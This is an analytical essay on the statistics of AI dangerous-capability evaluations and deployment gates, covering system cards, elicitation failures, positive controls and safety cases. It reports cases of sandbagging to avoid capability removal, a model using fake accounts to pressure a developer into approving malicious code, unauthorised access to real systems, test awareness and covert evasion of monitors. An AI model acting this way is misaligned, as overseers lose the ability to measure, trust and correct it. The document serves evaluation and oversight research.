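To show that two models are about equally capable, a developer needs to reverse the burden of proof. It first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the developer may claim equivalence only if the data reject this. An equivalence test requires the difference to be small in both directions. Regulators use such tests for generic drugs, which should deliver neither much more nor much less of the active ingredient than the original.

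For a dangerous capability, only an increase matters, so a one-sided version is enough. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test because they use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Here "worse" means more capable of harm. The developer calculates an upper bound on the increase in the success rate and checks whether this bound is below the margin.

In the example of 0 and 3 successes in 20, a natural margin would be four percentage points, the distance from the tolerable rate to the dangerous one. The observed increase is 15 points, far outside that margin, so the data that produced "no significant difference" do not show that the models are similar. Even if the new model had also had no successes, its true rate could be as high as 13.9%, and if the old model's true rate was zero, all of that would be an increase.

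The increase cannot exceed the new model's own success rate, so if the new model fails all of 59 trials, that limits the increase to under five percentage points, however little we know about the old model. When a capability is so rare that the old model nearly always fails, comparing the two models adds almost nothing to an ordinary upper bound on the new model's success rate.

Comparisons become more useful, and much more expensive, when both models often succeed. For two models with the same success rate p and a margin of δ, the number of trials each model needs is roughly

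n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ².

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority at the margin, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of establishing it when the models are equal. If both models succeed half the time and the margin is five points, each needs about 1,240 trials. Doubling the margin to ten points cuts this to about 310. Running both models on the same tasks also reduces the number of trials needed, because differences in task difficulty then affect the comparison less.

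The method requires a margin that the developer has fixed in advance and can defend. The 2026 protocol *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* applied the same logic to a single rate. Its 20 clean components were enough only because its tolerance of 0.20 was generous.

Non-inferiority tests still allow gradual drift. A developer that allows each new model to score four percentage points higher than the last could reach 20% in five releases, even if it carries out every test correctly. Developers should therefore compare each new model with one fixed model or with the danger line.

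### The wording of system cards

Most verdicts in system cards are specialists' judgments, based on many kinds of evidence, about whether a model has reached a threshold, rather than significance tests. A developer that never calculates a p-value can't mistake it for an error rate. But readers still have to work out what a negative finding means, and some of the phrases developers use, like "not significant", tell them that a search found nothing but not how good the search was.

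The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 says of the model's cyber abilities, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." The summary gives no threshold or number of attempts for this finding. It also says that the model met or exceeded Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, so the negative finding concerns one kind of ability in a model that is otherwise very capable. We would need to know how likely the tests were to reveal such an ability, if the model had it, to judge how much reassurance the finding offers.

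Anthropic gives better reasons for its verdict on biological and chemical weapons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. This comparison with a predecessor rests on specific failures that persisted, not on a failure to find a difference. A persistent weakness is evidence of a limit if the model needs the missing skill to replace a scarce expert. But the argument can be no stronger than the verdict on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty", a qualification that the summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't repeat.

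Anthropic also reports that its internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development due to AI. That could mean the measures rule out a doubling, or that they are too noisy to detect one. An estimate of the acceleration, with an upper bound, would distinguish between the two.

The summary adds that external testing produced findings consistent with Anthropic's determination on AI research. METR (2026) did the testing, using five tasks over ten business days, and describes its evaluation as preliminary. It asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, which is close to the question behind the threshold, but states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The phrase "consistent with" is accurate, but a reader might easily take it for independent confirmation, when even a weak test of a claim can produce findings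 consistent with it.

For smaller models, Anthropic relies on comparisons with larger ones. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its model reports, Anthropic (2026) reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so if Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the higher thresholds, Sonnet 5.5 doesn't either. It applies the same argument to Claude Haiku 5.5, which it tested for biological and chemical risks with automated tests only. This inference is stronger than one from "no significant difference" because it requires the new model to be weaker, which testers can show with scores far from zero.

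The inference fails if the smaller model is better at the one skill that matters. Anthropic discloses a possible case, in which Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic replies that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and had trouble with long, open-ended research tasks. This reply is an expert judgement about which skills are necessary, so a larger sample wouldn't make it more or less convincing.

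The Hub gives more usable numbers for tests of refusals. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests and refused one of the 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). The older Haiku 4.5 refused none, a difference Anthropic calls within the margin of error. The page gives the denominators, so readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves instead of relying on that phrase. If each request is an independent trial, the 95% upper bound is 1.0% for unsafe responses and 1.6% for needless refusals. Developers could report the same information for any dangerous-capability test that involves counts.

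OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can tell which results bear on the verdict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol "does not reach" it. "Does not reach" is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used for an earlier Astra model in August, so it needs stronger evidence.

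Some of the biological tests could not have produced a pass in any strict sense. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of one in which the model planned and ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI states that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning results, so no one can claim that the model fell below one. Another test, Bio-Probe, asks the model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Results from the same academic may be related, so the effective sample could be smaller than 21. OpenAI labels the test exploratory and doesn't present it as proof.

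OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats using a version of Astra without safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate a novice attacker without specialised knowledge, and concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The qualifier "in our tests" is apt because the finding covers a novice's prompts and is little evidence of what a specialist could get from the model with careful questioning. Counting each expert as one trial would give an upper bound of 78%, but it would leave out the experts' judgment of why an answer is poor and how far it falls short. The real evidence is in their reasons, which the public can't examine because OpenAI withheld the details for safety.

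The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent biological-risk evaluator SecureBio, describes "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct step change. SecureBio calls the model highly capable in the same sentence, and Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology on which experts score about 22%. The lack of a step change is not reassuring, because it means only that Astra is roughly as capable as earlier models that were already far above the expert baseline.

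One comparison in the same report needs no significance test. With the external safety filters switched off, earlier models refused every request to help evade DNA-order screening, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to notice a change this large, but it doesn't reliably show that nothing has changed.

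The same score can also mean different things for two models. According to OpenAI, Astra performed similarly to its predecessor on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. That is a conjecture, but an equivalence test on the scores couldn't refute it, because the test assumes that a score measures the same thing in both models.

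The older wording for the ChatGPT agent is a good model for reporting an unclear result. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" of High capability but didn't conclude that the agent was below the threshold.

Readers often can't check the wording against the data, since only one result in the nine disclosures that Kaur reviewed came with exact counts. A harm rate of 0% could come from 20 trials or from 2,000, and the upper bound would be 13.9% in the first case and 0.15% in the second. Without the counts, outsiders can seldom tell a strong pass from a weak one. Publishing the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials for each test would fix much of this, and would rarely reveal anything useful to an attacker. Kaur's finding concerns only what developers publish, so it doesn't show that they lack the counts or that their conclusions are wrong.

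The table applies these points to invented sentences of the kind that might appear in a report.

| Sentence in a report | Confusion | Sentence the data license |
|---|---|---|
| "With one success in 20 trials, we found no significant capability." | Treats "not significant" as "absent" | "The model can do the task. Its success rate under our procedure could be as high as 22%." |
| "The model passed at the 5% level, so there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous." | Reads an error rate as the probability of a hypothesis | "A model with a 5% success rate would pass this test at most 5% of the time." |
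| "The model had no successes in 100 trials, so our test has an error rate of 0.6%." (One success would also have been a pass.) | Reports a p-value as the error rate of the test | "Our rule passes a model with a 5% success rate 3.7% of the time. The p-value of this result is 0.6%." |
| "Given the observed success rate of zero, our test had 100% power." | Calculates power from the observed result | "Before the test, a model with a 1% success rate had a 74% chance of passing." (For 100 trials with one success allowed.) |
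| "Two successes in 100 trials is below our danger line of 7%." (The developer chose 7% afterwards.) | Fixes the threshold after seeing the score | "The model did not pass at our original line of 5%. The upper bound on its success rate is 6.2%." |
| "The new model, with 3 successes in 20, does not differ significantly from the old one, with none." | Treats a failure to find a difference as evidence of similarity | "The new model's success rate could be as high as 34%. We have not shown that it is no more capable than the old one." |
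| "Experts saw no indication of the capability." | Leaves out how hard the experts looked and what would have counted | "Two experts using simple prompts did not obtain a new threat. We had set no threshold for this exercise." |

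## When the test could not have drawn out the capability

Exact counts and careful wording don't help if the test could never have shown the capability. The likelihood ratios, severities and posteriors in the earlier sections all concern the success rate under a stated procedure. Kaur stresses that this rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling of trials as well as the model, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

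A model can falsely pass because the elicitation is too weak, because the model underperforms on purpose, or because the tasks don't represent the threat. Running more trials under the same procedure doesn't reveal any of these faults, since every trial shares them.

### Weak elicitation

Better tools can multiply a model's score, as new scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6. The size of the effect may depend on how strong the model is. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports 86,496 trials of coding agents, covering 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses (another name for scaffolding). It measures how often an agent caused a specified harm, such as leaking a password, while doing a programming job. The choice of harness affected the safety of strong models more than that of weak ones, which remained vulnerable in every harness. The benchmark measures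 behaviour, not dangerous capability, but this finding is a reason to doubt that a frontier model's result in one harness will hold in another.

A developer that knew the size of the gap could allow for it by running more trials. Suppose a better scaffold would raise the success rate 14-fold, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. A model with the dangerous rate of 5% under the good scaffold would then succeed only about 0.35% of the time under the poor one, and ruling out a rate of 0.35% takes 850 trials without a success, instead of 59. But the developer can measure the gap only by trying the better scaffold, and once it has that scaffold, it should use it for the test. The gap that matters is between today's best scaffold and whatever users build after the release, and nobody can measure that beforehand.

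### Sandbagging and test awareness

Sandbagging is intentional underperformance on something a model's developers are trying to measure. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts it with many other risks from misaligned AI, in which a model does well at something its developers didn't want.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an early demonstration in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, multiplication problems. The model's accuracy was 34% when they told it that its developer would remove its mathematical ability if it scored above 50%, and 99% when they told it that this would happen if it scored below 50%. Anyone who saw only the 34% would have concluded that the model was poor at multiplication. Because the researchers gave the model an explicit reason to fail, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but doesn't measure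 how often models do so in ordinary evaluations.

To underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise them, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do so more often than its predecessor. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour during a test, so the test results alone can't show which is right. Testers would have to vary how much the situation looks like a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

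A model that believes it is being tested isn't always more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may try harder to attack them. An evaluation may then overstate what it would do in deployment, which is the safer error for a capability test.

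### Tasks that do not represent the threat

A test may use the wrong task, even if the model performs as well as it can with the best tools. Kaur compares test tasks to the surrogate endpoints of medical trials, where researchers measure something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of something slow, such as strokes. The substitute supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people who will take the drug. In the biology studies that CSIS describes, a written task would have indicated a danger that a laboratory task did not. A poorly chosen task can also miss a danger, for example if it tests laboratory skill when the attackers already have that skill and lack only a plan.

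Some agents cause no harm only because they can't finish the task. An agent that fails to install a malicious software package, for instance, will not leak the passwords that the package was designed to steal. To address this part of the problem, Feng and colleagues paired each of their 212 risky tasks with a "capability twin", a harmless version of the same workflow, and scored an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin it had completed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks.

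Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could reverse this design by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If a model completes the harmless task but never the dangerous one, it may be refusing or holding back, or the dangerous task may need some further skill. A model that fails both is more likely to lack the ability, though a sandbagging model that recognises the pairing could also fail both.

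### A 10% chance that elicitation fails

A simple model shows how much damage these faults do to the statistics. Suppose there is a 10% chance that elicitation fails for the whole evaluation, so that every trial fails whatever the model can do. Otherwise the trials are independent, and the model succeeds on each with probability p. The probability of a clean record of n trials is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p)^n.

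However large n becomes, a dangerous model passes at least 10% of the time, so the severity of the claim that the success rate is below 5% can't exceed 0.9. A model with no ability always produces a clean record, so the likelihood ratio for complete inability over danger can't exceed 1/0.1, or 10. The table compares this case with one in which elicitation is certain to work.

| Clean trials | Chance of this record at a 5% rate | Ratio for complete inability over 5% | Ratio for 1% over 5% | Ratio for 1% over 5% if elicitation is certain to work |
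|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 59 | 14% | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 75 | 12% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 100 | 10.5% | 9.5 | 4.1 | 62 |
| 200 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 2.2 | 3,800 |
| 500 | 10.0% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 900 million |

The 20-trial test loses little strength because it was already weak. The 100-trial test loses most of its strength, as its ratio falls from 62 to 4.1. Even a 1% chance of failed elicitation would cut that ratio from 62 to 23.

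The ratio for 1% over 5% peaks near 4.4 at about 75 trials and then falls, so further clean trials weaken the evidence for the tolerable rate. A model with a 1% rate should succeed about five times in 500 trials. If it never does, the most likely explanation is that elicitation failed, which would produce the same result at either rate. For someone who starts with even odds between the two rates, the probability that elicitation failed rises from 10% to 37% after 100 clean trials and to 97% after 500. A long clean record is weaker evidence that elicitation failed if the model may have no ability at all, because such a model would never succeed anyway. For the same reason, the ratio for complete inability levels off at 10 instead of falling.

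The same 10% undermines the other two readings. Even a model that succeeds every time when elicitation works has a 10% chance of a clean record, so the result excludes no success rate at the 5% cut-off and no longer gives a useful 95% upper bound. The test also can't reach the 95% chance of detection that Neyman wanted before accepting a hypothesis. After 100 clean trials, the Bayesian developer who started with even odds between the two rates gives the tolerable rate a probability of 80%, instead of 98.4%. The sceptical colleague, who started at ten to one for the dangerous rate, gives the tolerable rate 29% instead of 86%.

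This is an extreme form of clustered trials, in which the whole evaluation is a single cluster. The statistical model's assumptions are crude. Real elicitation often fails only partly, which lowers the success rate without reducing it to zero. The statistical model also assumes that elicitation is equally likely to fail for tolerable and dangerous AI models. That is reasonable when a broken tool causes the failure, but not when the AI model is sandbagging, because one skilled enough to hide an ability from its testers is more likely to be dangerous in other ways.

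Suppose instead that elicitation fails for 20% of dangerous models and never for tolerable ones. One hundred clean trials then favour the 1% rate over the 5% rate by only 1.8 to 1, and 200 clean trials favour the 5% rate by 1.5 to 1. The direction reverses because a tolerable model would probably have succeeded at least once in 200 trials, while a dangerous model would have no successes if elicitation had failed.

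An error statistician will want the 10% to be the frequency with which this procedure fails on models that have the capability. A Bayesian can use a judgement about this particular model, but would also like to base that judgement on the frequency.

### Positive controls

Testers can use positive controls to estimate the frequency. They run the whole procedure on a model they know has the capability and see whether the procedure detects it. Chemists similarly add a known amount of a substance to a sample to check that their instrument detects it.

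Kaur generalises the likelihood ratio to show what such controls need to measure. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of a procedure draws harm out of a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it draws harm out of an acceptable one. A run that finds nothing then favours the acceptable model by

(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

In one of Kaur's illustrations, with invented rates, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then favours the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to favour a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would favour the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1, and even five failures would be weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. If it succeeded equally often against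 both, a failure would be no evidence at all. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on both success rates, so readers need red-teamers to report how often their attacks succeed against dangerous models and against acceptable ones.

The running example fits the same formula if we treat all 100 trials as one run. A 10% chance of failed elicitation lowers q₁ from 99.4% to 89.5% and q₀ from 63% to 57%, which is why the ratio falls so far.

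Establishing a high detection rate takes many controls. A procedure that detects only 90% of capable models has a 5.2% chance of detecting 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of detecting 29. Showing at least 90% detection with 95% confidence therefore requires 29 successes in a row. If the procedure fails once, it requires 46 models in total. Showing at least 99% detection with the same confidence requires 299 successes in a row.

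So the 10% chance of failed elicitation is the lowest a developer could defend at this confidence level after 29 perfect controls. After five perfect controls, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, and at that rate a clean record, however long, could favour complete inability over danger by at most 2.2 to 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the detection rate would put the chance of failure on the next capable model lower, at 14% after five successes and 3% after 29.

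Few developers have access to 29 models that can do a dangerous task, and several versions of one model don't count as independent controls. The controls also need to be barely capable of the task. A procedure may easily reveal the capability in a control model that succeeds at half its attempts and still miss it in a model that succeeds at 5%.

Tasks need controls as well. Feng and colleagues ran each pair of tasks with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for one run in which the harm occurred and one in which the model completed the harmless twin. Such runs show that both outcomes are possible in the test environment. If a pair lacked either run, they kept it only with a documented reason.

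Anthropic's search for security incidents included something close to a positive control. Its initial scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but did not cover another set in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The new scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Four successes out of four support a detection rate of at least 47% at 95% confidence, if the cases are independent. They probably aren't, because all four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. The new scan is still much better evidence than the first, which could not be checked against any known incident outside the transcripts it covered.

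### Controls and models that hide

Results from controls apply to a new model only if it responds to the procedure as they did. This is a fair assumption when the concern is weak prompts or a faulty tool. It is much less safe when the concern is sandbagging, because testers can know that a control has the capability only after some procedure has drawn it out. A model that successfully hides its ability never becomes a control, so even 29 successes in a row may show only that the procedure works on models that cooperate.

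One remedy is to train models to conceal an ability and then check whether the procedure recovers it. These controls cover only the kinds of concealment the testers thought of, and a trained habit of failing may be easier to break than a strategy the model developed on its own.

Combining several tests doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for how to behave. Kaur points out that everything the testers then observe passes through that policy, so all their evidence together can't carry more information than the policy does. Ten passed evaluations would then provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one evaluation than of ten.

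### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind faced this problem when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause such harm. It used the model's failures on test tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

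*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes a review by six people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the bias of a developer that writes its own safety case.

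The reviewers' verdict depends on how much is inferred from the failures. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Confirmation is weaker for the deployment claims because they require inferring a capability from a success rate under a stated procedure.

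In one of their three counter-arguments, the reviewers dispute this step. They object that DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, that the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests. DeepMind also hadn't specified the system it was assuring, and in use the model might have tools and accumulated context that it lacked in the tests. More fundamentally, the tests measure behaviour on particular tasks, while the safety claim is that an internal capability is absent. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the reviewers conclude that behavioural tests of a black box can't by themselves support a decision with such high stakes.

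No behavioural test could prove that a model isn't sandbagging. A model with situational awareness could even fail the tests for situational awareness on purpose. A defender of DeepMind's case might answer that sandbagging requires situational awareness, so a model that lacks it can't be hiding it. This answer assumes that the model lacks situational awareness, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. It is more persuasive when the model's limits also show in everyday use, where there is no test to recognise.

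The reviewers also question whether stealth is the right thing to test. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, an error in new code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth, only access to a powerful system whose ordinary controls failed. A model could therefore fail at every stealth task it is tested on and still be able to do great damage. The CrowdStrike case is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

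DeepMind had a small part in the review, clarifying its main claim before the work began and getting a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In its original paper, DeepMind had identified weaknesses in its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers reply that DeepMind neither measured these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They add that developers want models to understand their situation and plan creatively, so DeepMind would spend those months strengthening the abilities whose absence the case depends on. They are also unsure whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. If it was research, many of their criticisms apply to a use that DeepMind may never have intended.

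### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic addresses sandbagging more directly, by arguing that its models are not good enough at hiding. Its case on misalignment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. The case begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.

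Much of the rest of the case depends on this claim. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, finds that many later claims follow the same pattern. Anthropic has not observed some kind of misalignment and infers that it is unlikely, assuming that a model couldn't have carried it out in secret. The law of likelihood supports this inference if the assumption holds. But if misaligned models can hide their misalignment, finding nothing is almost as probable with misalignment as without it.

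Anthropic supports the claim with tests of the skills that hiding would require. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the results as showing that the models are bad at reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He objects that these findings also come from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and conceal them. Anthropic partly concedes this. It lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and test awareness more common, than it believes. It also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

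Anthropic says that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments of alignment. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. When elicitation fails mainly for dangerous models, as he describes, the average failure rate across all models is the wrong number to use.

The argument isn't entirely circular, because skill at hiding probably develops gradually. A model still getting good at it would sometimes slip, so weak covert skills in a series of models are some evidence about the next one. METR used similar reasoning about Claude Opus 4 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It partly disagreed with Anthropic about what the evaluations would reveal, and relied instead on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities. Both kinds of evidence weaken as models improve, and Anthropic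 lists a sudden change in capabilities with scale as another limitation.

Anthropic also has controls of a sort, in the models it has trained to be misaligned across a wide range of situations. Their misbehaviour was not subtle, which suggests that Anthropic would notice a model like them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this one of the weaker parts of the case. A deliberately misaligned model may be easier to spot than one that became misaligned by accident and learned to avoid notice.

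Monitoring has a mixed record in practice. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice its models' unintended internet access, or their attacks on real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Nothing suggests those models were trying to hide, which makes the lapse more worrying as evidence about oversight. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

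Outsiders have so far had limited means to check the claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess the reasoning but had no basis for estimating how often the tests would miss a model that was hiding.

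Oversight may also be getting harder. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Anthropic's claim covers models as they stood on 15 July 2026, so a developer that wants to use the same argument for a later model will have to test those covert skills again.

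## Decision rules for a deployment gate

A developer that has finished testing still has to decide whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, test it further or withhold it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written rules for this decision, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that offer the most advanced models there. None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how often a dangerous model may pass.

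### The rules in force

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy also called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models tested and the danger threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations couldn't yet support a precise figure, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). From then on, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

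This put the burden of proof on the company, which affected how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model gave significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background. It couldn't clearly rule this out for Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model gave such help either. It therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stronger protections it had prepared for models above the threshold. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It kept the weaker protections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day.

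In the current version of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. It doesn't commit to following this recommendation alone, because a developer that paused by itself would leave less careful ones to set the pace. Anthropic bases its own decisions on a Risk Report, which it writes every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, must approve it too. Anthropic does promise to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model and can't make the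 strong argument.

Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold has also become harder. In its policy log for February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgement alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

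Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had tentatively concluded that the model itself did not meet the threshold. A gate based only on one model's test results can't detect this kind of danger.

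OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't mention a level of assurance. When OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6.2 Astra, it tightened security and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, including during training. But reaching a threshold doesn't block a release. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is the first model at the High level for AI self-improvement that it has deployed externally.

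Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a more permissive default, under which a model counts as acceptable for release if Google's assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed capability levels. The safety margin comes from "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn Google that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses one, Google examines it more closely and may add mitigations, or may move the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. One of Google's lower levels reverses the burden of proof, because a model reaches it if its stealth and situational awareness mean that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further mitigations.

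Companies that sign the EU code must set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and apply them before putting a model on the market. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add protections and assess the model again. The recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* cite the precautionary principle and often call for state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but each company chooses its size.

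Under any of these rules, the developer still has to decide whether 20 clean trials are enough, or 100.

### When release costs less than withholding

A loss ratio makes that decision explicit. Let the cost of needlessly withholding a tolerable model be 1, and the cost of releasing a dangerous one be L. The expected cost of release is then L times the probability that the model is dangerous, and the expected cost of withholding is the probability that it is tolerable. Release is the cheaper choice if the odds that the model is tolerable are at least L to 1. By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the likelihood ratio divided by the prior odds of danger, so the rule is:

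release if likelihood ratio ≥ L × prior odds of danger.

Kaur derives the same rule with the likelihood ratio turned over.

In the running example, 0 successes in 100 trials give a likelihood ratio of 62. With even prior odds, the model passes if the loss ratio is 50 and fails if it is 100. Passing takes 95 trials without a success at a loss ratio of 50, and 112 at a loss ratio of 100. If the model had succeeded once in the 100 trials, the likelihood ratio would be 12 and the model would fail at either loss ratio.

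The same clean record easily passes an error-control gate with a missed-danger rate of 5%, which needs only 59 clean trials. The two gates disagree because the 5% gate implies a much lower loss ratio. After 59 clean trials the likelihood ratio is 11, so someone who starts with even odds should release the model only if releasing a dangerous model is at most 11 times as bad as needlessly withholding a tolerable one. Few people would accept a ratio that low for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

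The rule requires many more clean prompts when the harm is rarer. Kaur considers a regulator with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, who wants evidence that a model's harm rate is half of some elevated rate. This takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

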